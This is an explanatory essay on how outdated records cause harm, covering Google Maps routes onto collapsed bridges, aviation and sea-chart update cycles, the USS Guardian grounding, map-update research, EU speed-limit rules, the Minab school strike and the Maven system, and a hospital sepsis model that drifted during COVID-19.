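Police opened a case against two assistant engineers and two junior engineers from the department, along with unknown persons. Accounts differ on whether a Google official was also accused. The Deccan Herald reported that a regional Google Maps official was under investigation but that the case did not yet name him. ETV Bharat's *Bareilly Bridge Accident* (2024) counted Google's regional manager among the accused, while Deshmukh (2024), in *Google Maps Official, PWD Engineers Booked After Car Fell Off Under-construction Bridge*, said that police had arrested all five. The most reliable account is probably the district magistrate's list, quoted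 in the Deccan Herald, which contained only the four engineers and "unknown persons". In India, opening a case starts an investigation and doesn't require an arrest.

Google offered its sympathies and said it was working with the authorities. By 27 November it had removed the route, and the public works department had built a wall and barricades at the bridge entrance and put up closure signs. ETV Bharat reported that the district had sent its findings to the state government and was waiting for a decision.

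### Who knew, and who had to answer for it

The Hickory record had been wrong for more than nine years when Paxson died, so even a check every five years would have caught it. The Ramganga error was probably much more recent, and if the floods came in the 2024 monsoon, a yearly check could easily have missed it. Only a prompt message from the people who knew of the damage would have corrected it in time.

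In Hickory, residents, the county, a congressman's office and two television stations knew by 2016 that the bridge was missing. But the road was private, so no public agency was responsible for it and no official had the job of telling map companies. That was left to residents, who used a feedback form. On the Ramganga in Uttar Pradesh, a public agency was responsible for the bridge. Its engineers knew of the danger and built a wall, but no report suggests that they or anybody else told Google before the crash. So Google seems not to have been told about the Ramganga bridge, whereas in Hickory, if the complaint is accurate, it was told and failed to act.

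This difference should matter for Google's share of the blame. The case against the company is much stronger for the two years after September 2020 than for the seven years before. On the Ramganga, the case against Google rests on what it should have found out for itself. The police opened their case under section 105 of India's criminal code, which covers culpable homicide not amounting to murder. That offence requires intention or knowledge, beyond mere carelessness, and a lesser offence covers deaths by negligence. Engineers who had seen the broken bridge are therefore far more exposed to the charge than a Google manager who may never have heard of it.

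The two legal systems also divided responsibility differently. In Hickory, a widow sued a map company and private landowners for damages, and no public body was a defendant. In Uttar Pradesh, the state began a criminal case, mainly against its own engineers. Neither the lawsuit nor the police case treats the driver as the person at fault, although North Carolina's rule would let the defendants raise the issue.

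A civil claim against Google in India might fail for a different reason. The Consumer Protection Act of 2019 excludes free services, and Outlook Business reports a debate over whether it applies to Google Maps. A navigation app earns money from its users in other ways, so exempting it because it is free would give them less protection than buyers of a paper map. Google might also invoke section 79 of the Information Technology Act, which protects online intermediaries from liability for information that others supply. This defence is more convincing for a restaurant review than for a route that Google's own software chose.

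If liability depended on what a company was told, however, each report submitted through "Suggest an edit" would be potential evidence against the company. A provider without such a feature would face less legal risk, but its maps would be worse for drivers. A court could avoid this problem by also asking what the company should have known from its own data. At Snow Creek, the court would ask how many drivers Google Maps had sent to the bridge and how many had reached the other side.

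## How road maps, aeronautical charts and sea charts are kept current

When Hickory residents reported the missing bridge, Google had no deadline for acting, and no public body was required to tell the company about the road. Aviation and shipping have such deadlines, and international rules require governments to publish changes and crews to use current information.

### The 28-day cycle in aviation

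Pilots depend on stored information about routes, runways, radio beacons and restricted airspace. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, sets the rules for updating it. Its *Annex 15* (2018) requires states to introduce significant changes to air routes, permanent danger areas and similar matters on the same dates worldwide, 28 days apart. This system is called AIRAC, short for aeronautical information regulation and control, and ICAO has already listed its dates up to 2029.

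States must also publish each change at least 42 days before it takes effect, according to an ICAO paper from 2012, so that the information can reach users at least 28 days before. If an airport wants a new approach route to start on 24 December 2026, one of the common dates, the national information service has to publish it by 12 November, and airlines and database suppliers should have it by 26 November. On 24 December, controllers begin to use the route and the database that contains it takes effect. The full lead time is longer, because staff have to check the change before they publish it. Airservices Australia's *Document amendment calendar* tells data owners to allow for this before each cut-off date.

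The cycle keeps databases accurate by making planned changes wait for a common date. When an air route changes on one of these dates, the old database shows it correctly until that database's last day. A road map can go out of date at any point between editions, because road builders don't follow the map's schedule. The disadvantage of the cycle is that new routes take longer to come into use. An airport that has its route ready on 12 November can use it six weeks later, but one that is ready on 13 November has to wait until 21 January, almost ten weeks.

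Each edition also has an expiry date. An aircraft's navigation database includes the dates between which it is valid, so the crew can check that it is current before take-off, which a driver using a phone map cannot do.

Runways can also close without warning. Pilots learn of such closures from a NOTAM, a short text notice about a temporary or sudden change, which they have to read before they fly. The database may still show the runway as open, so the safeguard works only if the pilot reads the notice and remembers it at the right moment. According to Flying, an American magazine for pilots, some chart revisions are not valid until their effective date, while others, including some that follow from notices, can be used on receipt. The magazine reports that many pilots understand the system poorly, partly because their instructors don't understand it either.

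### Weekly corrections at sea

Hydrographic offices, the national agencies that make sea charts, publish corrections every week as Notices to Mariners. A notice identifies the chart, the position and the change, such as a new wreck or a buoy that has moved. On a paper chart, a ship's officer draws the correction by hand and writes the notice's number in the margin. British notices also give the number of the previous correction to the same chart, so officers can tell if they have missed one. For an electronic chart, the officer loads an update file. Warnings that can't wait a week go out by radio.

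SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea, requires ships to carry charts that are adequate and up to date for the voyage. The captain and owner are responsible for this, and port inspectors can check it. The crew therefore does part of the updating that a map company does for drivers. The treaty's navigation rules exempt warships, and navies set their own standards for them.

Both systems pass on what the publishing office knows, so they do not protect users from a mistake that the office has made and not noticed, or has corrected in one place but not in another.

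### USS Guardian and the misplaced reef

On 17 January 2013, USS Guardian, a US Navy minesweeper, ran aground on Tubbataha Reef in the Sulu Sea while sailing from Subic Bay in the Philippines to Indonesia. GMA Network, a Philippine broadcaster, reported that the ship damaged about 2,346 square metres of the reef, a World Heritage Site. Salvage workers had to remove the ship piece by piece.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which makes the Navy's charts, had three that showed the reef. Chartier (2013), in *Digital Nautical Chart (DNC) Discrepancies, Immediate Actions and Way Ahead*, gave the agency's account of what had happened to each:

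| Chart | Reef's position in January 2013 |
|---|---|
| Paper chart 92033 | Correct |
| Digital general chart, for the open ocean | Close to the paper chart |
| Digital coastal chart, at a larger scale | 7.7 nautical miles (14 km) too far east-south-east |

The coastal chart was wrong rather than outdated, since the reef had not moved. In 2009 the agency took the reef's position from a single satellite image with the wrong location data and did not compare the result with its other charts. The general chart had also received an imagery update, but the agency later corrected it with a Navy survey and did not correct the coastal chart. Chartier lists a second lapse in 2011, when staff did not follow procedures and again did not compare the charts. This was presumably when they corrected only the general chart.

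The captain, Mark Rice, noticed that the two digital charts disagreed. According to Military Times' *minesweeper's loss was preventable* (2013), he knew that the general chart put the ship's track right over a reef, but accepted the route because it was a few miles clear on the coastal chart. He explained that "it is well known that general charts are inaccurate". His preference for the coastal chart was understandable, since larger-scale charts normally show more detail and navigators learn to favour them. But the Navy required him and his team to investigate the discrepancy, and they didn't. The ship ran aground almost exactly where the general chart had placed the reef.

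The crew had another clue in the reef's lighthouse, which Chartier says has a range of 15 nautical miles and flashes white every five seconds. A ship heading for it at ten knots would have had the light within range for about an hour and a half. The light should have been several miles off to one side, according to the coastal chart. Nextgov's *How a Misplaced Reef on a Digital Chart Helped Destroy a Navy* (2013) reports that the Pacific Fleet's investigation found the crew relied exclusively on GPS and ignored the lighthouse. Accurate GPS did not help because the error was in the chart on which the crew plotted the ship's position.

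The investigators called the grounding "entirely preventable". Breaking Defense (2013) quotes their conclusion that it would not have happened if the three senior officers had done their duty once they knew the charts differed. That seems right, since comparing the digital charts with the paper one would have taken minutes, and a course a few miles further out would have added perhaps an hour. But the same argument applies to the agency, which had the correct position on two of its own charts and far more ships relying on the third.

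Within about two days of the grounding, the agency broadcast a warning giving the area where the coastal chart was unsafe, and by 23 January it had posted a corrected chart. It also reviewed all 3,731 sets of charts in its digital collection in about a week. Of these, 798 used imagery, 81 needed a detailed look, 25 had discrepancies and seven had errors that mattered for navigation, six of them off Chile. A similar review in 2009 would probably have caught the misplaced reef.

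The agency then planned a production database that would hold each feature only once. With every chart drawn from the same record of the reef, nobody could correct the general chart and forget the coastal one. But if the faulty image had gone into such a database, every digital chart would have shown the reef in the same wrong place, and Rice would have had no discrepancy to notice.

### How a change reaches a road map

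A road map company has to find most changes for itself, though public authorities supply some information. Google draws on more than 1,000 outside sources, including national mapping agencies, local governments and housing developers, and has a tool that lets local governments upload new roads and addresses. Its staff also look for news of changes. According to Google (2014), they started each day by working out which roads would close for the Labor Day holiday or which streets in Denmark had new names.

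European law partly brings authorities into this process. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2022) builds on 2015 rules about how road authorities, road operators and service providers exchange and update road data. Nothing in the reports from Uttar Pradesh suggests that its engineers had a comparable way to share data about the Ramganga bridge.

Mapmakers can update road maps using images from survey cars and satellites. Software can draw a new map from a recent image and compare it with the stored map, but any mistake in the new map then looks like a change in the road. *Updating Street Maps using Changes Detected in Satellite Imagery* (Bastani, He et al., 2021) instead compares satellite images of the same place from different dates and updates the map only where the road has visibly changed. This cut the error rate of map updates to a quarter of its previous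 level. For example, a tree that hides a road in both images no longer counts as a road closure. However, the method won't find errors that were in the map before the first image was taken.

Phone movements are another source of map updates. They reveal new roads more easily than closed ones, because a few cars driving across what the map shows as a field are strong evidence of a road, whereas a closure shows up only as missing traffic. Until a new road is added to the map, drivers may still be sent on longer routes. *Road Network Fusion for Incremental Map Updates* (2018) found Google Maps suggesting a route in Doha, Qatar, that was almost twice as long as the best one, which had existed for more than a year.

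Review causes part of that delay. In 2018, a large team of Google employees called operators had to approve any possible change to the road network. Some types of information now skip this step. *How AI and imagery build a self-updating map* (Bolling and Bohl) describes a Google model that identifies business hours that are probably wrong and immediately replaces them with a prediction. The company can accept more mistakes in business hours than in data about bridges, because a wrong closing time is a nuisance.

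Google says it updates its map "every second of every day" and receives more than 20 million contributions a day from users. Daniel (2024), in *New in Maps*, put the total at over 100 million updates a day. In *Number of Daily Map Updates*, O'Beirne used a statement by Apple executives to calculate that the company made an average of 2,015 corrections a day in response to customers between September 2012 and February 2016.

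These figures show how busy the companies are, but not how long a change takes to reach the map. A company could make 100 million updates a day and still show a bridge for nine years after it was gone. None of these statements gives the useful figure, which is how long an app keeps sending drivers down a road after it closes, preferably with the worst cases as well as the average.

*PGU-Decoder* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network used on the maps of Amap, a navigation app owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The network works out how roads connect inside junctions, finds where lanes merge or split, and marks where cars may drive. People used to check every result but now check between 3% and 7%, depending on the task. The company estimates that the yearly cost of manual work has fallen from 41 million yuan to 1.94 million. Updates are now hourly instead of weekly.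 In recent random checks, 98.36% of junctions had every connection correct.

The remaining errors are significant at this scale. Amap's map includes 2.31 million junctions, and the company updates about 10% of the road network each year. If it updates the same share of junctions, about 3,800 a year would contain a mistake.

Moving from weekly to hourly updates also helps less than it might seem, because the network works on road data that the company has already collected. Suppose the whole 10% represented real changes on the ground, and Amap took 30 days to learn of each. This delay alone would leave about 0.8% of the road network out of date at any time. Weekly updates would add an average of three and a half days, leaving another 0.1% out of date. Hourly updates would remove almost all of that 0.1% but would not reduce the 0.8%.

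### Cars that compare their map with the road

Automated vehicles could shorten the time it takes to discover a change, because they have cameras and often carry a high-definition map with the position of each lane and crossing. The car can compare the two as it drives. *RTMap* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. The system sorts map elements into those that still match the road, those that are outdated and those that are new. It treats a stored element as outdated if the element gets a low confidence score when the system looks for it in the camera images. The car reports its findings to a central server, which combines reports from several trips into a new map.

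Du and colleagues tested the change detector on a public dataset of drives through places where the road had really changed, with crossings added or removed. They measured its accuracy on changed scenes, its accuracy on unchanged scenes, and the mean of the two. Random guessing gives a mean of 50%.

| Method | Changed scenes | Unchanged scenes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method, from the dataset's creators | 40.0% | 68.2% | 54.1% |
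| RTMap | 48.9% | 66.0% | 57.4% |

The new system is better overall, but it still missed just over half of the changes and raised a false alarm in about a third of unchanged scenes. Since most roads are unchanged on most days, false alarms would far outnumber correct ones. If one scene in 100 has changed, 10,000 scenes would produce about 49 correct alarms and 3,366 false ones, so about 1.4% of alarms would be correct.

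Many cars together could do much better. If 100 cars pass the same crossing and their mistakes are independent, a changed crossing would produce about 49 alarms and an unchanged one about 34. Chance variation is only about five alarms either way, so the server could usually tell the two cases apart. But cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same crossing, which weakens the argument considerably. *Assessing the Impact of Fleet Size on Crowdsourced Mapping* (2026) uses simulation to study the question and lists noise, sparse sampling and differences between sensors as problems at every stage.

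Du and colleagues did find that the combined map improved with repeated trips. On straight roads, its mean average precision, a score for how many map elements the system finds and places correctly, rose from 45.6% on the second trip to 57.6% on the third. The best system without a stored map scored 39.9%. But they tested this on only 15 groups of overlapping drives. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) still calls reliable detection of every local change an open problem. Collecting 100 passes would also take a long time on a quiet road like the one in Hickory.

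### The European rule on speed limit data

New cars in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance, which shows the driver the speed limit and either warns when the car exceeds it or holds the car back. The system may get the limit from cameras that read road signs, from a map, from roadside signals or from a combination. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the same accuracy requirement for all of these methods. In a driving test on public roads, the system has to get the limit right over 90% or more of the whole route. It must also reach 80% on each type of road: urban roads, other ordinary roads, and motorways or similar roads. The test leaves out some special conditions, such as limits that depend on the weather.

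The manufacturer must maintain that accuracy for at least 14 years after building the car. If the system uses map data, the manufacturer must offer updates at least once a year, free for seven years and for a reasonable fee after that. The version of the data must be easy to verify, and the car's instructions must explain that the system needs regular updates.

The gap between seven and 14 years is awkward. Suppose that 2% of speed limits change each year and a car relies entirely on a map that was perfect when new. Without updates, the map's accuracy would fall below 90% after a little over five years. An owner who doesn't pay for updates after the free period could reach that point while the manufacturer is still responsible for the system's accuracy. A camera reduces the problem because it reads the current sign, so manufacturers have a good reason to use both a camera and a map.

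The system must also indicate when the speed limit is unknown, and any assumed value it displays must have a question mark next to it. An outdated limit in the map gets no question mark, because the system treats it as known. The driver remains responsible for obeying the actual limit, and the instructions must explain that too.

### What the stricter regimes have, and what it costs

The clearest difference is that aviation makes someone answerable for each fact. The Irish Aviation Authority's *Guidance Material on Aeronautical Information Regulation and Control (AIRAC)* (2025) defines the "data originator" as the party accountable for the data it supplies. At the Ramganga bridge, the public works department could have filled that role. In Hickory, it is hard to say who would have, since it was unclear even who owned the road.

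Advance notice would suit only some road changes. Authorities know about a planned closure weeks ahead and could publish it in a form that map companies can use, but news of a burst water main shouldn't wait for the next edition. Expiry dates would be even harder to adopt for road maps. An airline can ground an aircraft until it has a current database, but a driver whose map expired would have to navigate without one, and for most trips an old map is much better than none. Drivers also lack the training and working time that pilots and ships' officers have for reading notices.

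Cost per user is a weaker excuse. Amap's estimate of 41 million yuan a year for checking every result by hand is about 0.0003 yuan per request, since its system handles 360 million requests a day. The estimate covers only three jobs and excludes data collection, so it greatly understates the cost of a carefully maintained map. But a company of this size can probably afford to have people check reports of collapsed bridges, which are a tiny fraction of all updates.

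After the Guardian grounding, the chart agency warned ships away from the area days before it had a corrected chart ready. Hydrographic offices also mark some dangers as reported but unconfirmed, so navigators can avoid them while the office investigates. A map company could do the same with a report of a missing bridge and show a caution on the road until someone has checked. To keep such cautions rare, the company would have to reserve them for dangers that could kill. If the report about 24th Street Place had been false, a caution would have sent drivers on a detour of a few minutes.

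## The strike on a school in Minab and an outdated target database

Armed forces also keep records of places, but the people who live there can't see the entries or suggest corrections. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. Eleven days later, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had attributed the strike to a targeting mistake. The school building stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base and had once been part of it. American officers had drawn up the coordinates from old data that still labelled the building a military target.

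The Pentagon has not published its findings, so most of what the public knows about the cause comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously. They largely agree that the data was old, but disagree about how large a part software played.

### The death toll

The missiles struck during school hours, while staff were calling parents to come and collect their children. Death tolls differ by source. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, according to CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore). Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died, most of them children. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva said 150 students had died, according to *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* (Ali and Stewart, 2026).

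Estimates published outside Iran are mostly lower. Michigan Public (2026), an American radio station, reported at least 165 civilian deaths. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports that a Bloomberg investigation from September counted more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iran's government has a motive to exaggerate, but even the lower figures would make this one of the worst cases of civilian harm by American forces in decades.

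### How a building becomes a target

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of potential targets abroad. According to *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, each site has a "basic encyclopedia" number and an agency responsible for keeping its entry current. The school's entry was probably the responsibility of either the DIA or the intelligence staff of Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Unlike the private road in Hickory, the school therefore had somebody responsible for its record, at least on paper.

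The main database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Congress's audit office criticised long-standing weaknesses in the system in 2020. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

Before a strike, an entry should go through several checks:

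1. Target development. Officers select a site, confirm that it is a military objective and work out its coordinates. If the DIA's data is old, they are supposed to compare it with newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the same agency that misplaced Tubbataha Reef on a Navy chart.
2. Vetting. Analysts check the accuracy of the intelligence about the site. This step is optional under American doctrine, although a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign.
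3. Legal review. A military lawyer confirms that the target is lawful.
4. Approval. A commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, signs off on the strike.

The legal review depends on the quality of the earlier checks. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* points out that a lawyer whose file describes the building as a naval facility has no reason to object. The doctrine requires current data, but none of these accounts mentions an expiry date for entries, like the one an aircraft's navigation database has.

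Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested the optional vetting for Minab. Staff had added hundreds of sites to the target list in the preceding weeks. But a former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the Minab site had not already been on a list, since the United States had been planning for a possible war with Iran for decades.

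### From naval base to school

The site changed years before the strike, and satellites recorded much of the change. The dates in the table come from Erfan, The Philadelphia Inquirer, The Decoder and two accounts of a CNN report: The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) and 袁's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
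| 2013 | Imagery shows the building and the naval base in one compound |
| By 2016 | A fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance |
| 2018 | Imagery shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the target database |
| 2022 | New walls separate a medical clinic from the buildings around it |
| December 2025 | Imagery shows people apparently playing in the school yard |
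| 28 February 2026 | The strike |

This chronology suggests that the entry was accurate at first and later became outdated. There is some doubt, because the New York Times could not establish when the school opened, and one of the Washington Post's sources said the target list described the building as a factory. If it was never a factory, that label was wrong from the start. According to most accounts, however, the building had belonged to the base.

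The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the fence, the entrance and the pitch already existed, and the planners might have been able to recognise the school without newer pictures. The fence and the separate entrance were better clues than the football pitch, which a barracks can also have. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* argues that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current images with older ones.

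The analyst who spotted the changes in 2019 made that comparison or a similar one. But the note went into a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database, and it never reached the commanders. According to The Decoder, analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. At least two other intelligence databases have also never been linked to the target database.

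The Hickory report reached the company that could correct the map. In Minab, the military owned the record and employed the person who knew it was wrong, but the note stayed in the analyst's tool and would have reached the record only if somebody had copied it across by hand.

Some targeting experts hope software will compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and send any conflicts to a person for review. This probably would have flagged the school, because it had a website and its play area had been visible on Google Earth since 2017. Public maps can be wrong too, as the bridge cases show, but a mistaken alert would only take some of an analyst's time.

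### The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

On 7 July 2026, CNN reported, citing three anonymous sources, that the target-development platform had sent senior commanders messages warning that the intelligence behind the targets was years old. According to Common Dreams, the messages said the targets "needed to be re-vetted". The commanders approved the strikes anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", to avoid delaying the target lists at the start of the war. 袁 adds that both databases, MIDB and MARS, showed that staff had to update the information on Iranian targets before using it.

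The sources said Pentagon leaders kept urging officers to supply targets quickly, in the last days before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts updated mobile, high-priority targets first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. Many lower-priority entries were still out of date when the war began, and some relied on ten-year-old information.

This order makes sense because a launcher's position can be out of date within hours, and the launcher threatens American troops. But a building on a naval base doesn't move, so commanders could have postponed that strike until somebody had looked at a recent image. They would have lost some surprise, since people and equipment could have left the base in the meantime.

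The time needed for checks also seems manageable. The New York Times reports that the two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional commands. If each check takes an hour, 100 analysts could check 1,000 targets in ten hours. Some checks would take longer, and the analysts had other work. But the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so they partly set their own deadline.

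Even if each entry in a target list is unlikely to be out of date, the chance that at least one is can be high. Suppose, for illustration, that one military building in 1,000 passes into civilian use each year and that 300 targets have entries ten years old. Each target then has about a 1% chance of now being a civilian building. The list would contain about three such buildings on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 95%. A commander approving targets one at a time could reasonably think each was probably fine, even though the list very likely included a civilian building.

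According to Erfan's account of the Bloomberg investigation, the Pentagon had also cut about 90% of the staff in its units for preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on the team reviewed the Minab site. Such a team might have asked what stood next to the base, even without knowing about the analyst's note.

CNN's account still needs confirmation from documents. The reported warnings were about the age of the data, and nobody has said that any of them mentioned a school. If the same warning appeared on hundreds of targets, commanders could not have used it to identify which was most dangerous to approve. It would still have alerted them that the entry needed another check, a warning Paxson did not get from Google Maps.

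### What Maven and Claude did

Central Command planned the campaign with the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the American company Palantir. It combines data from more than 150 sources, according to *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it merges radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven also identifies the unit best placed to strike a target and proposes how to do so.

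The American version of Maven ran partly on Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Reports differ on what Claude did. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times writes that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Washington Post reports that Maven as a whole suggested targets, issued coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. These accounts could be compatible if "suggesting" mostly meant picking from entries already in the database.

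None of these reports establishes whether Maven suggested the school, whether Claude processed its entry, or whether the warning about old data was visible in Maven. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to human failings. Semafor's sources also blamed people.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", but a person can make the final decision without checking the facts behind it.

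Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software had caused the strike. The company later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people have missed. This suggests such a check was technically possible, but adding it after the strike is not an admission of fault.

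Anthropic declined to comment to the Washington Post in March. The company forbids the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and was then suing the government in a dispute over such restrictions. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

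Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", goes further than the article, in which officials involved in the unpublished review blamed outdated intelligence and staff cuts as well as overreliance on Maven. AI may have contributed most by speeding up targeting. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven reduced hours of staff work on each list to minutes. Without Maven, the school would still have had the wrong label, but strikes on low-priority buildings might have waited until analysts had time to check them.

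### Whether software gave an old record false authority

Just Security suggests that Maven may also have contributed without creating the error. If it took in old target codes without checking them, it may have given the error a "false aura of analytical confidence". This would have made a difference only if someone trusted the entry more because it came through Maven and would otherwise have checked it.

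The Bloomberg investigation offers some support. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. Anyone who relied on it to do so would take the absence of an alert as reassurance, which is an omission error and a form of automation bias. The number of sources makes this mistake easier to make, because a system that combines 150 of them seems likely to detect a contradiction, even though it can't use an analyst's note that never reaches it.

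However, if the commanders knew the data was old and went ahead to save time, as CNN's account suggests, the software had not misled them about its age. The experiment with clinicians by Gaube and colleagues, though not about targeting, also suggests that labeling advice as AI-generated adds little to its authority. It seems more likely that staff expected Maven to run a check it did not run, a mistake they could also have made about a human department.

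Military planners made much the same mistake in 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. Using outdated maps, the CIA wrongly identified a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The building was the Chinese embassy, and the American strike on it killed three Chinese citizens. The planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, the CIA's director, told Congress that "database maintenance is one of the basic elements of our intelligence effort" and that it had suffered because his staff were stretched thin.

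The Belgrade error is only partly comparable, because the building there had never been the arms agency's headquarters, whereas the school in Minab had once belonged to the base. But in both cases people took an entry from an intelligence agency as evidence that somebody had recently checked it, a mistake people can apparently make without AI.

### The duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* both explain that the duty also binds it as customary law. The protocol also presumes that a school is civilian in cases of doubt. The Washington Post reported that the school may still have had ties to the Revolutionary Guard's navy, but experts said that a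 school is not a lawful target just because it is beside a base, or even inside one.

Which precautions are feasible depends on the time and resources available. Just Security argues that using data years out of date is hard to reconcile with this standard, because the site was fixed and commercial satellite images showed its civilian use. Human Rights Watch concluded that the US military "clearly" had not taken all feasible precautions. This judgement seems right if CNN's account is accurate, since the platform had flagged the need for another check. It would be less certain if the staff preparing the target had never seen the warnings.

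A breach of this duty is not automatically a war crime. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, prosecutors would have to show that somebody intentionally attacked a civilian object. Human Rights Watch uses a broader standard that includes recklessness. Dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, can cover negligence, and Just Security considers it the more realistic charge.

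According to a Just Security analysis published in March, before CNN reported the warnings, a case against commanders was unlikely to succeed without evidence that somebody had specifically warned them of the misclassification. CNN's report probably would not prove intent, because a warning that the data was old is weaker evidence than a warning that the building was a school. It does make recklessness or dereliction easier to argue. It also weakens the defence, available under American law, that commanders reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful, because the people who approved the strike had reason to doubt the database entry.

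### An investigation without published findings

The military opened a formal investigation in March and assigned it to an officer from outside Central Command. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that, according to lawmakers, the officer submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command then kept it, and a US official said the delay was because the failures went back years and needed more examination.

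Cohen's sources also said that nobody had ordered the last stage of the usual damage assessment, in which analysts review all the available intelligence about a strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace this stage. Central Command had restricted access to the interviews, so officers still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from them.

On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of its probe of the strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). President Trump, who had at first blamed Iran for the strike, said that month he doubted there could be a conclusive report. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. The Pentagon had still not published it by 26 November, almost nine months after the strike, according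 to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

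## Hospital risk models whose accuracy changes after deployment

A hospital risk model stores a relation between patients' features and an outcome, and that relation can weaken even when every record in the hospital's files is correct. An analyst could have corrected the false entry in the database that listed the school in Minab, but a risk model has no such entry to correct.

### The sepsis alert that a Michigan hospital switched off

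Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail, and patients who get antibiotics early are more likely to survive. Many American hospitals use software that calculates each patient's sepsis risk from the electronic health record and alerts staff when it is high. The University of Michigan's hospital used one such program, the Epic Sepsis Model from the records company Epic Systems. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) report in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the hospital's clinical AI committee, which one of them chairs, turned the model off in April 2020 because COVID-19 had changed the hospital's patients and the model was producing spurious alerts.

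The main problem was fever. Before the pandemic, a fever was a fairly good sign of bacterial infection, but in April 2020 many patients had one because of the virus. In a hypothetical example, 30 of 100 feverish patients have bacterial sepsis. Adding 100 feverish COVID-19 patients, of whom only five have bacterial sepsis, lowers the share from 30% to 17.5%. The same fever then indicates a lower risk, which is concept drift in the narrow sense, even though bacteria cause fevers just as before.

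*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compares the model's alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including Michigan's, in the third week before and the third week after each system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. Alerts nevertheless rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The cancellations explain only part of the increase in this share, because even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised it to only 14%.

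Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were correct. More than a quarter of COVID-19 patients in American hospitals during the first wave needed intensive care or died, so some of the extra alerts may have identified people who were dangerously ill. The alerts could still have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis. The Michigan case is therefore good evidence that a change in patients can make an alert unworkable, but weaker evidence that the model's predictions became worse.

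The model also had faults that predated the pandemic. According to a 2025 review, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, an independent test found that it identified only 33% of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance in a later test, which used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests. Much of its apparent accuracy probably came from doctors' actions, such as ordering a test because they already suspected sepsis. This flaw was present from the start, but a model that depends on doctors' habits is also likely to become less accurate when those habits change.

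Nurses at the Michigan hospital reported that there were too many alerts, and the hospital paused them three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. In Hickory, where the people who knew about the bridge had no say over the map, the correction took three years from the first documented report.

### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

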